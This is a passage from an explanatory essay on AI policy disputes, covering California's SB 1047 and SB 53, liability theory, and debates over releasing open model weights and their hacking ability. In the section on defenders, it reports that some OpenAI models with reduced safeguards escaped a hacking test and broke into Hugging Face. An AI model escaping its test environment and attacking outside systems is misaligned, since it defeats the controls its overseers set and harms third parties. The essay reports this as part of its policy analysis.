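He gave two other reasons for the veto. The bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of their use, so it could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. He also said it wasn't based on enough evidence about how AI was developing.

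The August amendments addressed neither complaint. The new $10 million minimum reassured start-ups, but it made the bill rely more on cost, which Newsom disliked. Andreessen Horowitz wanted the bill to cover fewer models, while Newsom's complaint supported covering some of the smaller ones, so Wiener could not have satisfied both by moving the threshold.

### Where Calvin and Ball disagreed

Calvin came closer to finding cruxes when he debated Dean Ball, a researcher at the Mercatus Center who had opposed the bill since the day after its text appeared. The podcaster Nathan Labenz hosted the debate that August in *Final Analysis on CA's AI Bill SB 1047*. Calvin and Ball agreed on what the amended bill said, so they could discuss whether it was a good idea.

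For Ball, the fundamental question was how fast AI would improve. American law has mostly regulated what people do with software, not the software itself, so he thought a law on models would be a radical break even if its first steps were small. To justify it, he wanted strong evidence that AI would improve dramatically within five to ten years, and he thought it quite possible that progress would fizzle out.

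Calvin didn't think the bill depended on that forecast. A pause would be a costly mistake if AI turned out to be harmless, but safety tests and published protocols are fairly cheap, and developers would have to pay for catastrophes only if they happened. He compared the bill to starting work on a vaccine before anyone knows whether a new virus will cause a pandemic.

Ball's view of the bill therefore depended on the pace of AI progress, while Calvin's did not. They disagreed about how much harm the bill would do if progress stalled. Ball imagined an ambitious prosecutor who knows only that a hacker used GPT-4, brings a case anyway, and gets a bad ruling that becomes the national standard. Calvin replied that judges already make law this way when they decide what counts as reasonable care.

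They also disagreed about what Congress would do. Ball couldn't believe that it would do nothing if AI models did terrifying things for three years. Calvin expected it to react too late and then let a few security officials make drastic decisions in secret. Ball accepted that this was the main risk of waiting.

Ball named some things that would make him more favourable. He thought a simplified federal version of the bill could be enough for the next few years. He also said "reasonable care" would make much more sense if developers could give open models safeguards that other people couldn't easily remove. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety is linked to the bill's co-sponsor, was working on such safeguards, so researchers could test this point of disagreement in a laboratory.

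A long argument over existing law was less useful. Wiener said developers already faced much broader liability than his bill would create. Andreessen Horowitz and Ball replied that people rarely win negligence cases against software companies, partly because customers sign away their rights. Calvin answered that a bank attacked by a hacker never signed the hacker's contract with the AI developer. Since then, a federal judge in Florida has let negligence and product liability claims proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI, but that case concerns harm to a user rather than a third party.

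Even a clear answer about the strength of existing liability might not have changed anyone's position on SB 1047. If existing liability is weak, the bill would have burdened developers more, as its opponents said, but it would also have done more to deter carelessness than if existing liability is strong.

### Did the two sides want the same thing?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published two analyses of the dispute. In the first, written before the veto, Kohler wrote that people disagreed about whether frontier models could cause a catastrophe, whether the federal government would act in time, whether it would be better to regulate misuse, and whether society should accept some risk of catastrophe in exchange for AI's benefits.

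In October, Kohler and Klaus (2024) gave a simpler account in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*. They wrote that supporters and opponents generally wanted both innovation and safety, but disagreed about how likely and how imminent various harms were.

This describes Ball quite well. It also fits Lofgren and Eshoo, who thought the bill concentrated on speculative dangers and neglected existing ones such as scams. It doesn't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic took different positions, since both companies, as Labenz pointed out, seemed to expect very powerful AI soon. According to Ball, they disagreed about whether California should be the one to regulate. It also doesn't explain Newsom, who agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe but still vetoed the bill.

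The disputes were also about who should pay when someone misuses a model. Y Combinator wrote that the people who misuse a model should be responsible. Andreessen Horowitz added that making bioweapons and attacking computer networks are already crimes. Anthropic agreed that nobody should sue a laptop maker because a terrorist planned an attack on one of its laptops, since the company couldn't have prevented it. But it argued that developers can train an AI system to refuse to help, and so have a duty to try.

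Part of this disagreement is about cause and effect, which researchers can study by measuring how often a trained model still helps an attacker. The rest is about fairness. Suppose training stops most misuse, but a terrorist who still gets the model's help has no money. One person may want the developer to compensate the victims because it profited from the model, while another may think it wrong to make a careful company pay for somebody else's crime.

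Kohler's four questions are therefore a better guide to the dispute than the later summary. The question about accepting risk comes closest to the issue of who pays, but it treats society as a single party. Legislators writing a liability law have to choose whether the developer or the victims pay.

### When the harm is bigger than the company

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts should hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable, as they do people who carry out abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under negligence law, victims have to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. If nobody knows how to make a powerful model safe, there may be no such precaution, in which case the developer pays nothing.

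Strict liability is attractive because people don't have to agree about the danger beforehand. Anthropic made a similar case for relying on deterrence in its July letter, and thought this approach should appeal to honest sceptics. A company that believes catastrophe is impossible can skip the precautions and accept the risk of a lawsuit.

But this works only if the company could pay for the damage. Suppose a company is worth $50 billion, and its model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is just $50 million. It would have no financial reason to spend $100 million on a safeguard that eliminated the danger. No ordinary insurer would cover the full $1 trillion.

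Weil proposes making companies pay for the danger earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases. Suppose the same flaw has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident first. If the court then awarded $9.5 billion in punitive damages, the company's expected loss would rise by the missing $950 million, and it could afford to pay. If the chance of a minor accident were only 1%, the award would have to be $95 billion, nearly twice what the company is worth. The method therefore depends on dangerous models causing smaller accidents before a catastrophe. It also requires a court to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, which liability was supposed to make unnecessary.

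Weil would also make developers buy insurance. Insurers would then have a reason to inspect developers and charge the careless ones more. But insurers may struggle to set premiums because they have no record of AI catastrophes. The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. Since 1957 it has required reactor operators to carry insurance and has limited their total liability, which leaves the public to bear some of the risk of the worst accidents.

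Causation is also hard to prove. Victims normally have to show that the defendant more likely than not caused their loss. Suppose hackers would have had a 40% chance of success without AI, and a model raised it to 60%. The model then made the difference in 20 of every 60 successful attacks. Each victim can show only a one in three chance that the model caused their loss, so every victim loses their case and the developer pays nothing. If the hackers' chance without AI had been 20%, the chance that the model caused the loss would be two in three, and the developer would have to pay every victim. SB 1047's phrase "materially enabled" might have allowed courts to avoid this all-or-nothing result, but Ball's worry about the first ruling applies here too.

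The economist Steven Shavell explained in 1984 that liability works better when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Advanced AI fits both cases. Anthropic stressed that developers know more about the risks than officials do, while people who want rules in advance tend to stress that developers couldn't pay for the harm. These claims don't contradict each other, so legislators have to decide which problem is worse.

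### What later laws kept and dropped

Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The attorney general can fine a company up to $1 million for a violation. The law imposes no general duty of reasonable care, requires no audits and creates no new liability for harm.

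SB 53 is close to the first two parts of Anthropic's 2024 proposal, that companies should publish a safety protocol and be honest about it. It also gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked. But it leaves out the third part, shared liability for catastrophes, which Anthropic had called the core of its proposal.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 anyway, and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. That phrase describes the original SB 1047 better than the amended version, which Anthropic had praised for leaving the details of safety protocols to companies. Ball also spoke well of SB 53, which fits his fear of what courts and prosecutors might do with a vague standard of care.

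Newsom signed SB 53 even though it still identifies frontier models by computing power, with the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and reserves its strictest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. So his objection to selecting models by size can't have been enough on its own to make him reject a bill, though he may have minded it less when the duties were lighter. His request for evidence is a more convincing reason for the veto, because he appointed a group of experts afterward and Wiener based SB 53 partly on their report.

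New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing frontier models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much like the ban in SB 1047. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's new law. The final version relies on disclosure instead of the ban.

If people had disagreed only about how likely and imminent the danger was, the case for liability should have grown stronger by now. AI hasn't fizzled out, as Ball thought it might, and politicians in both states have accepted that the risk is serious enough for a law. Yet they agreed on disclosure and left liability out. This suggests that people also disagreed about who should pay for harm. But legislators may have passed what they could while companies lobbied against the rest and Congress threatened to override them.

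Europe is a useful comparison because its main liability proposal came from the European Union, not from a single member state, so companies couldn't object that the wrong level of government was acting. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have made it easier for victims to obtain evidence and prove that an AI system had caused their loss. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

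But the EU didn't abandon liability altogether. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to apply a revised directive on defective products, which treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to show that the maker was careless. If technical complexity makes it too hard to prove that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, courts may presume it, but victims still have to show that the product was probably defective. The directive covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, so it deals with ordinary accidents better than with a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer.

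Two 2025 bills in Congress take opposite approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, from senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would let people sue developers over defective AI systems. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from lawsuits over mistakes made by doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use their AI, if the developers publish how their models work and where they fail. Lummis's bill would reduce liability in exchange for disclosure, while Anthropic had wanted both liability and disclosure.

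Congress had still passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, so Calvin's doubts about waiting for one look reasonable so far. The Senate's draft bill includes a duty of care, which was the central idea of SB 1047, and would impose it at the federal level, where OpenAI said it preferred regulation. If OpenAI opposed that duty too, that would be good evidence that California's role was never its main objection.

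## What did the disputes over releasing model weights turn on?

Laws on pauses and liability are mostly written for developers that stay in control of their models. A developer that publishes the weights gives up that control, because anyone can then copy the model, alter it and run it in private. People have argued since 2019 about when publishing weights is worth the risk.

### The GPT-2 release

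In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. The company feared that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others by email and fill social media with abuse, so it first published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It released the rest in stages over nine months, ending with the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), OpenAI hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. The company's report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), mentions "minimal evidence of misuse so far".

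People who had thought the danger exaggerated could take this as proof, while those who had wanted caution could answer that the delay had worked. Neither could refute the other, because nobody could observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. The stages provided a little evidence, since a few months without trouble from one version suggested that trouble from the next was less likely. To learn more, both sides would have had to say beforehand how much misuse they expected after each stage.

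Z.ai, a Chinese developer, did something similar in August 2026. It held back the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the model lent credibility to both sides of the debate, much as GPT-2 had.

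### What "open" can mean

People often describe the choice as open against closed, but developers have more than two options.

| What the developer does | What outsiders can do | Can the developer stop them later? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the model private | Nothing | Not needed | DeepMind's Chinchilla |
| Hosts it for approved organisations | Use it under supervision | Yes | OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models for exploiting security flaws |
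| Hosts it for the public | Use it within the developer's rules | Yes | GPT-4 |
| Publishes the weights | Run and alter it in private | No | GLM-5.2 |
| Publishes weights, training data and code | Also study and repeat the training | No | OLMo, from the research institute Ai2 |

Many people use "open source" for both of the last two rows. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source requires. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, treats the two categories as points on a spectrum, with Nvidia's Nemotron models in between because Nvidia publishes much but not all of their data.

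Different arguments for openness support different kinds of access. A hospital that wants to keep patients' records on its own computers needs only the weights. A researcher who wants to know where a model's biases come from also needs the training data. An auditor who wants to test a model for dangerous abilities may need only supervised access. When they say what access they need instead of using the word "open", some of these people turn out not to disagree with someone who opposes publishing the weights of the most powerful models.

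The supervised options depend on good security. Stability AI began by hosting its image generator Stable Diffusion and planned to publish the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Six questions about one risk

The best-known tool for sorting out these arguments is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, older software or closed models. It comes from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper's 25 authors included Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who later wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

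Their framework has six steps. Here is how they applied it in February 2024 to attackers who use AI to find flaws in software:

1. Identify the threat. Lone hackers, small groups or governments could use an open model to search for flaws automatically.
2. Describe the risk without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, including free ones, and need to find only one flaw that works.
3. Describe the existing defences. Defenders use the same tools to find flaws first, pay outsiders who report them, and build several layers of protection.
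4. Look for evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded in using an open model this way. Closed models are easier to monitor, but searching for flaws is also legitimate work, so a developer can't easily tell who is misusing them.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk. Defenders can use AI too, and they have better access to their own systems than attackers do.
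6. State the assumptions. Defenders must keep their better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models mustn't greatly shift the balance between attack and defence.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, but they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. Open models had already made vast numbers of these images, users could easily get round the safeguards, and some of the models ran on a phone.

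Two people who disagree about a release can go through the steps and see where their answers first differ. Suppose an open model gives accurate information about viruses that could cause a pandemic. One person calls this dangerous, and another replies that the same information is on the internet. They agree about the model but differ at step 2, which they can test by giving one group of volunteers the model and another only a search engine. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven studies they examined left at least one step incomplete. The studies reached conflicting conclusions partly because they answered different questions.

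The framework also helps identify when a conclusion no longer holds. By late 2026, the answer at step 4 had changed. Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. The research group Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the code of security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to the browser's users. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the model turned the fixes into working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. The assumptions at step 6 also look weaker. These changes don't make the 2024 conclusion wrong for 2024 models.

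Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their framework doesn't weigh a release's risks against its benefits, can't deal with risks nobody has thought of, and sets aside the possibility that AI might take over.

### The case for caution

Three months earlier, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) had argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. When people find a flaw in ordinary software, its developers can usually fix it, so publishing the code tends to help defenders more than attackers. Seger and colleagues expected the reverse for very capable AI, because attackers can remove a model's safeguards or train it to do new harm, flaws in a model are hard to repair, and nobody can make users install the repaired version. They also thought developers could get many of the benefits of publishing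 in safer ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access.

Kapoor and colleagues counted the paper's treatment of cyberattacks among the six incomplete studies, but the two groups disagree less than this suggests. Seger and colleagues accepted that the models of 2023 were probably below the threshold for the most extreme risks, and that open-source development had so far done more good than harm. Kapoor and colleagues accepted that marginal risk would change as models improved. They differ mainly over what to do while the evidence is missing. Seger and colleagues want developers to assess the risks before they publish, and governments to enforce this when the stakes are high enough. Kapoor and colleagues want better evidence of added risk, and warn against assuming that closed models are safer.

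Another objection to marginal risk is that many small increases can add up to a large one. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth compared with the best model already available. If the chance starts at 5%, the first release may raise it to 5.5%. After twelve such releases it is 5% × 1.1¹², or about 16%, even though no developer has broken the rule.

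A regulator can address this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what attackers could do in 2024. But for a single developer, existing models are the right baseline, because withholding the twelfth model wouldn't remove the other eleven. The fixed baseline is useful to someone who can influence the whole series, such as a government or a group of developers acting together. People who argue over which baseline is correct may therefore be advising different decision-makers.

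*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a comparison on the day of release can't settle how much harm a model will do, because users may train it further. It recommends deciding in advance what should trigger retesting. It also notes that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what was already available, a complaint Kapoor and colleagues made two years earlier.

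### The government's answer in 2024

President Biden's executive order on AI asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) invited public comments and published its conclusions in July 2024. It considered three policies: restricting the release of weights, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness.

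NTIA (2024) found too little evidence to show either that restrictions on releasing model weights were justified or that they never would be. It therefore recommended monitoring, with the government collecting and evaluating evidence and being ready to respond.

Someone who shared Seger and colleagues' worries about future models could accept this, and so could someone who thought the existing models were harmless. It postponed the dispute but identified a factual question that the government could work on. American and British officials now test leading open models regularly.

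### How much does a release add for attackers?

The lag of the best open-weight models behind the best closed ones is usually measured in months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, used two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were similar to those of a closed model from four months earlier.

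In October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The estimate doesn't show that the gap had widened since July, because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests.

The gap in general ability is smaller. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on a collection of benchmarks and found when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its developer published the weights a month earlier. The gap grows by a day each day until somebody publishes a better open model, so anyone quoting it should give the date.

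| Measured by | What was measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months on average |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | About 3 months |

The measured gap also depends on the test. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Open models may look better on public tests because their developers can train for those tests. All these figures compare open models with closed ones that outsiders can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to the strongest existing models is probably larger.

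The gap in months between open models and the leading models doesn't measure how much damage an open model could do. If the gap stays at six months while the leading models improve, open models still become more dangerous every year. In April 2026, two closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI said it couldn't predict from its results whether open models would make similar jumps.

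Direct tests of attacks are more informative, but they go out of date quickly. In July, American and British testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that required exploiting real software flaws. It never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code on the target, while the best closed models did so about 20 times on average with their safeguards off. This suggested that the alarm about open models was exaggerated. A few weeks later, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on the same benchmark, compared with 32% for Kimi K3 and 78% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

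### Do defenders gain as much?

In July 2026, after Kimi K3 came close to the best American models, reports spread that the White House might ban Chinese open models. Microsoft organised an open letter against restrictions, and 235 companies and organisations eventually signed it (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The signatories argued that open weights let many more people find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards, as with open-source software. They asked for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" (Microsoft, 2026).

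Anthropic didn't sign. In a statement Anthropic published three days later, Dario Amodei wrote that broad access seemed at least as likely to favor attackers as defenders. His main example was biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a vaccine campaign takes years. He thought rigorous tests before release should settle the question.

Such tests can settle only part of the dispute. They can show whether a model helps someone make a virus, but not how long a country would need to vaccinate its people. For software, the equivalent question is whether users receive a fix before an attacker can exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment shows that attackers can now sometimes exploit it first. Browser developers could respond by sending out fixes sooner, but no comparable step would speed up a vaccine campaign as much. So someone could reasonably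 favour publishing a model that is good at hacking and oppose publishing one that is equally good at virology.

The best evidence that open models help defenders comes from an accident. In July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models, with many of their safeguards reduced, had escaped from a hacking test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. When Hugging Face investigated, the leading American models refused to help with hacking questions, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that the defenders had weaker tools than the attacker, and that keeping the weights closed hadn't prevented the attack.

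This is a strong argument against giving defenders only models that refuse such work, but a weaker one for publishing weights, because a developer could instead give vetted defenders a hosted model with fewer restrictions. Mishcon de Reya itself recommends a similar arrangement.

### Does irreversibility deserve extra weight?

Kapoor and colleagues, Seger and colleagues, AISI and Amodei all say that publishing weights is irreversible, and nobody in this dispute denies it. They can still disagree about how much irreversibility should count.

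Suppose a developer thinks that publishing a model has a 90% chance of doing $10 billion of good and a 10% chance of doing $60 billion of harm. Publishing at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60, or $3 billion on average. Now suppose that waiting six months would reduce the good by $1 billion but reveal whether the model is dangerous. The developer could then publish the model only if it was safe, which is worth 0.9 × 9, or $8.1 billion on average. Waiting is much better, even though publishing at once would also do more good than harm on average.

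If nobody learns anything in the six months and the developer publishes anyway, the average falls to 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 60, or $2.1 billion. So irreversibility is a good reason to wait only if people will learn something or strengthen their defences in the meantime. Two people who disagree about Z.ai's two-week delay should therefore ask what the security partners could find and fix in that time.

Scott Alexander thinks society can wait until open models cause serious harm before banning them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments will then quickly ban them. He thinks a campaign for an earlier ban would fail and use up political support that AI safety advocates need for other causes. A ban after the damage wouldn't recall models already published, but it could prevent the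 release of more dangerous ones.

Alexander's argument depends on small disasters coming before large ones. This is plausible for hacking, because attacks happen every day. Bioterrorism is so rare that there might be no small attack before a large one. Suppose people attempt it once every three years on average, and AI goes from doubling an attack's deadliness to multiplying it by a thousand within a year. The chance of no attempt during that year is about 72%. Alexander acknowledges this risk, but he expects AI to make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and thinks hacking alone would get governments' attention.

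### Who gains power?

The letter's signatories also objected to leaving advanced AI "in the hands of a few providers". Alexander, who is neutral about open weights, compares people who own their AI to free farmers and people who rent it to serfs. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* argues that tighter limits on access would concentrate power in a few companies and agencies and divert money and attention from repairing vulnerable computer systems.

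A government can have a great deal of control over a closed model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An order like this could not have switched off a model that people had already downloaded. People who fear criminals may find that control reassuring, while people who fear governments or large companies may see it as the best reason to want open models. Both groups agree on what happened, so their disagreement is largely about values.

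Amodei is most worried about a different concentration of power, in which an authoritarian government builds the strongest AI and uses it for repression or military superiority. He writes that publishing weights is irrelevant to this fear, since the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its army. He therefore wants to keep advanced chips out of China and to stop companies from copying American models through large-scale training on their answers.

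The case for openness also has limits, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024. Open models can increase competition among companies that build products on them, but they are unlikely to do much to reduce concentration in the chip market.

Commercial interests explain only some of the positions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, so most had little to lose from open ones. But Google and OpenAI, which do sell such access, had also signed by 27 July, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Critics accused Anthropic of wanting to protect its business. A large company could more easily afford mandatory tests, though Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities.

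### Do national limits matter when others publish?

By Raschka's measure, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December. The best Chinese open model was about three months ahead of Ergo. If America alone had stopped its companies from publishing weights, an attacker could still have downloaded a better model from China. On these figures, that restriction would have had very little effect on attackers' general abilities, and would have left American users who want open models more dependent on China.

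Amodei argues that banning American companies from using Chinese models wouldn't help either, because criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and says the tests would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to at least some limits, since it also wants to avoid bioterrorism. Z.ai's delay is slight evidence for this, because it shows that a Chinese company will sometimes hold back a model over its risks.

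The American government has so far avoided a general ban. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, reported that the White House showed companies a plan in August for voluntary tests before release. The plan covers closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities and exempts open models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that officials might review open models later if their abilities increase sharply. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found no ban by mid-October but found restrictions on what government agencies may buy.

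The exemption makes sense if the only question is which models are most capable. It makes less sense if irreversibility matters, because a developer can withdraw a closed model if a test after release goes badly, while only a test before release can keep an open model from people who would misuse it.

### Did measuring the gap change anyone's mind?

Of the questions these disputes turned on, researchers can now best measure how much open models help attackers compared with closed ones. This evidence has had a modest effect on people's positions. Z.ai published its model's hacking scores and delayed releasing the weights, but only by two weeks. OpenAI signed the letter against restrictions in July. In August its president, Greg Brockman, linked to the launch of GLM-5.3 and warned that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat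 landscape". This was a change of emphasis after new evidence rather than a demand for a ban, though GLM-5.3 also competes with OpenAI's products.

One reason for the small effect is that people who accept similar figures draw different conclusions from them. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare. That is also a reason for laboratories to limit access to their strongest models, provided that defenders are among those who get access. OpenAI and Anthropic limit access by making organisations register. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues that such limits hardly matter if open models will soon catch up. Alexander cites a gap of about six months as a reason to stay neutral, because closed models, if they are safe, will have time to warn people about dangerous open models and help them prepare.

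Little would change for these three if the gap between open and closed models shrank from six months to five. If the gap closed entirely, AISI would lose its time to prepare, Alexander would lose one of his reasons for neutrality, and Uren's case would be even stronger.

Alexander did change his mind about openness, but because of a different fact. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work because he assumed powerful AI would consist of algorithms that anyone could take and improve. He now thinks advanced AI also needs enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but can't become a frontier laboratory.
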